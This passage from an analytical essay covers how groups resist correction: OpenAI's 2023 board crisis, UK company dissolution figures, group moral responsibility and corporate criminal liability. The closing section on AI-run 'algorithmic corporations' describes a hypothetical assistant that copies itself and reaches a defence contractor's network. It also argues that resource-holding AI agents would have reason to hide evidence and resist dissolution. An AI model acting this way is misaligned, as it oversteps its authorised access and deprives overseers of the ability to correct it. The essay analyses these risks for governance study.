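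Most of this pressure came from members protecting what they valued. Employees had careers and often shares at stake, and many were loyal to Altman or thought the board was wrong. If the board could have replaced all 700 overnight with equally able strangers, their threat to leave would have had no force. But one would expect resistance by OpenAI itself to continue after such a replacement.

Two of the signatures are harder to explain this way. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and had told him he was dismissed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had complained to the board about how Altman managed the company. She later testified that he had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Yet she was the first to sign the letter, and she said in 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman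 hadn't returned.

By her own account, Murati put the company's survival ahead of her doubts about its leader, much as a party member may give up a favourite policy so that the party has a programme it can defend. If enough people in any senior post at OpenAI would have done the same, whatever they personally had to lose, that would be evidence that the group itself was resisting correction. One officer's account of her motives isn't enough to show this, and Helen Toner, a former director, testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind was blowing.

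It is also unclear whether the board or the staff acted as OpenAI. On French's view, the board's decisions were OpenAI's decisions, so OpenAI dismissed its chief executive and then reversed the decision. But if OpenAI's structure consists of the rules people actually follow, the staff's refusal shows that the board had less authority than its charter gave it. In that case, the board was more like an outside regulator whose attempt at correction failed.

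### Companies that close quietly

Famous cases of companies resisting closure are a misleading sample, because few people write about companies that close without fuss. Companies House's *Companies register activities April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) records 726,735 dissolutions in the United Kingdom in that year, out of about 5.4 million companies on the register. The companies that closed were four and a half years old on average.

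Figures for April to June 2026, from Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026), show how companies leave the register:

| Route | Companies dissolved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary: the company applies to close | 80,643 | 52% |
| Compulsory: the registrar removes a company that seems inactive or has not filed its papers | 67,815 | 43% |
| Liquidation: someone sells its assets and pays its creditors | 8,057 | 5% |

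More than half the companies applied to close. Many of the compulsory closures probably involved companies that nobody bothered to maintain. Inertia can end an organisation as well as preserve it, since a company that does nothing is eventually removed from the register.

Some companies seem to avoid removal by sending in their missing accounts. In the same quarter, the registrar published first notices of compulsory removal for 126,219 companies, nearly twice as many as it removed by that route. Late filing probably explains part of the gap, though the two figures cover different companies at different stages, and a computer failure slowed removals in June. One director can file the accounts in an afternoon, so we can learn little from it about whether the company is an agent.

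These figures count strongly against the idea that companies in general fight to survive. They are weaker evidence about group agents, because the register includes companies that have never traded or that consist of one person. A company whose sole owner retires has no goal beyond the owner's. A fairer test would measure how often companies resisted closure when their goals were unfinished and their staff had other jobs to go to, counting only companies with long-standing procedures and many staff. Kuipers's point that the surviving companies tend to act as though they wanted to survive would fit either result.

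### When a group is fit to be held responsible

Blaming or punishing a group is a milder correction than closing it. List and Pettit argue in their 2011 book that an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

- The choice matters morally, because the agent can do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- The agent can understand this and has access to the evidence it needs to judge the options.
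- The agent has the control it needs to choose between them.

A ferry company deciding whether to pay for safety equipment faces such a choice. It can meet the second condition if its members put moral questions on its agenda, such as whether passengers' safety is worth the cost, and settle them by the procedure they use for other questions.

The third condition is the most difficult, because some person always performs the act, and that person's control may seem to leave none for the group. List and Pettit answer with the example of water boiling in a sealed flask. One molecule hits the glass and cracks it, but if that molecule had missed, another would have done the same. The boiling therefore controls whether the flask breaks, even though a particular molecule breaks it. In the same way, a company may arrange its work so that someone or other will almost certainly make a particular mistake.

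The *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry Pettit uses to illustrate a responsibility gap, fits this description. It left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes. The man whose job was to close the doors was asleep, the officer who should have made sure they were closed believed someone was on the way to do it, and the captain assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge showing whether the doors were closed, but managers on shore had dismissed the idea. Each person's failure was fairly ordinary, but together they were enough to sink the ship. The company could have fitted the light or required a report before every departure, so it had more control over this kind of accident than any of the crew.

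List and Pettit also think it can be useful to hold a group responsible before it is fully fit to be held responsible. Parents do this with teenagers in the hope that the teenagers will become more responsible. A fine might likewise lead a company to create the safety committee it should have had.

In a 2019 article that List cites, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that neither robots nor groups can be morally responsible. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that responsibility depends partly on how agents acquired their values. Suppose brainwashers secretly give a kind person a murderer's values overnight. The next morning, the victim may reason as well as anyone, but isn't responsible for acting on those values, because the brainwashing bypassed the victim's ability to assess them. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot's engineers put it in a similar position, even if it has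 every capacity a moral agent needs. One can make the same argument about a company and its founders.

The objection, like Szigeti's question of who chose a group's first rules, is weaker against a company that has since used its own procedures to revise its aims. Shareholders can still rewrite those aims whenever they like, which no parent can do to an adult child. But if they do it by a vote under the company's rules, they look more like part of a company that is changing its own mind than like brainwashers.

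Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right about blame, a penalty could still change what a company does. Whether a group is fit to bear responsibility is a separate question from whether it is worth punishing. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) finds support for the view that groups are fit to bear legal responsibilities, but raises objections to what List and Pettit say about the value of giving groups such responsibilities.

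### How the law decides what a company knew and did

To punish a company, a court must connect it with a guilty act and usually a guilty state of mind. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The law required the bank to report such withdrawals, and it hadn't. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the other parts, the bank knew them all. A federal appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and that a company's knowledge is the sum of the pieces.

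Under this very simple aggregation procedure, the group knows whatever any of its members knows. It can't produce a contradiction like the contract court's, because people can know only what is true, and truths never contradict one another. The rule would not work for beliefs, since employees often disagree. It also credits a bank with knowledge it may have had no way to put together. Still, the practical case for the rule is that without it, a company could protect itself by making sure that no employee learned enough to be guilty. Later American courts have been more reluctant to combine several innocent states of mind into a guilty intention.

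English law traditionally held a company guilty only if an individual who represented its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence, as HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* describes. The manslaughter prosecution of the *Herald*'s owners collapsed under this test in 1990. The judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but the prosecution couldn't prove the crime against anyone senior enough to count as the company. The test favoured large companies, whose directors are usually far from the work that goes wrong.

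Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes in December 2023 and has now relaxed it for all crimes through section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which came into force on 29 June 2026. If a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the organisation is also guilty. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, with a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or deciding how to manage them. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the organisation approved of the act or knew about it, and can still use the older test instead, as Mondaq notes.

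The new rule makes companies easier to convict, but it still depends on finding one guilty manager. The rule wouldn't have helped in the *Herald* case if every senior person had been only slightly careless. For deaths, Parliament had already dealt with that problem in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which lets a jury convict an organisation if the way its senior managers ran it was a substantial part of a gross failure of care. That Act is closer to List and Pettit's view, because guilt under it depends on how the organisation worked.

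Section 250 can also make a company guilty when it has done little wrong. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) points out that a company may be liable even if it was the victim of its manager's crime. Hargreaves's *Section 250* (2026) stresses that a company can't defend itself by proving that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the offence. A careful company may therefore be guilty of the same crime as a careless one, though a judge can take the difference into account when setting the fine. The rule gives every company a reason to watch its managers, but a conviction under it is weak evidence that the company itself was at fault.

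### Companies that AI systems would run

Courts know where to find a company's managers, but it can be harder to identify the AI systems responsible for a harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from other firms. Three months later, the police report that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, the others deny responsibility, and nobody can say how many agents there were.

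List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if it can act as a moral agent or if someone else has agreed to take on its liability. Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which would serve a similar purpose. Identifiable people would own it, and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Its actions would need a secure digital certificate to be legally valid, and the AI manager holding the certificate could give other systems limited permission to use it.

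The certificate would make each action traceable to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues also want to give the law a stable agent to punish. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, and they would hold both through A-corps. A manager would therefore have a strong reason to share control only with systems with the same goals. Careless managers would lose their resources to others, and their A-corps would die out. The surviving A-corps should be coherent agents that obey the law to avoid losing resources, even if no AI system inside them cares about the law. If this worked, the state would be deliberately creating the conditions for group agents.

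A fine deters only those who can pay it. Suppose a fraud would earn an A-corp $1 million and the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent. The fine has to be more than $10 million to make the fraud unprofitable on average. If the A-corp owns only $2 million, its expected loss is at most $200,000, and no fine will deter it. Human companies with limited liability create the same problem, which is one reason governments make some of them carry insurance. Owners of A-corps could also be liable, but only if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

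A more serious difficulty is that an agent that cares about losing its resources also has a reason to avoid correction. It may respond to the threat of a fine by taking more care, or by hiding the evidence. In the earlier formula, a successful A-corp would assign dissolution a low value c, so it would give up a lot to prevent it. Competition would also favour the A-corps that were best at keeping what they had. Soares and colleagues would rather have a system with no incentive to resist than one that has an incentive but faces obstacles.

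The two proposals are therefore in tension, because punishment works on agents that mind losing something and Soares and colleagues want agents that don't mind being stopped. A state could reduce the danger by keeping the power to cancel an A-corp's certificate, which would be something like an off switch for any action that needs legal recognition, such as spending money in a bank account. Cancelling a certificate wouldn't stop AI systems running on stolen computers, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and those agents had no assets for a court to seize.

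### What each kind of correction changes

Fines, dismissals, new charters and dissolution act on different parts of a group, so each works in some cases and not in others.

| Correction | What it acts on | When it is likely to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | The cost of an action | The group adjusts what it does to what it costs | The group can't pay, or treats the fine as a price worth paying |
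| Removing managers | The people in charge | The conduct depended on those people | Their successors face the same rules and rewards, or the staff follow the old managers |
| Changing the charter | The goals and procedures | The charter really guides decisions | Staff and supporters carry on as before |
| Dissolution | The organisation as a whole | Its staff, money and records disperse | The same people start again under another name |

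The right correction depends on why the group is carrying on. If inspectors are visiting boilers out of habit, cancelling the Monday list will do more than fining their agency. If they are protecting their salaries, offering them other jobs may be easier than fighting them. Removing the managers would do little in either case, since their replacements would inherit the same list and salaries.

If the agency itself is resisting, changing its goal addresses the cause, but the agency has a reason to prevent that change. Whoever makes the change therefore needs some power that doesn't depend on the agency's cooperation, such as control of its budget. OpenAI's board lacked this kind of power over the staff. The foundation that pays for the tuberculosis research would have it, as long as the chemists couldn't raise money elsewhere. The foundation could change their criterion and pay only for work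 that met the new one.

The new goal also has to reach the records and routines that guide everyday choices. O'Connor could announce a new mission in one press conference, but many of his chapters went on thinking of themselves as a polio charity. A group that relies on software may be easier to change if editing one file changes how it handles every later request, though this may also make it easier to change for the worse, because fewer people are there to notice.

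Dissolution is the most drastic correction, but it only ends the group's legal existence. The people, equipment and habits that made the group behave as it did may survive. A fraudulent firm can close and reopen within days under a new name, with the same customer list. British courts can therefore ban the directors of a failed company from running another one for up to fifteen years. If the group included AI systems, a court would also have to find and delete any copies of them.
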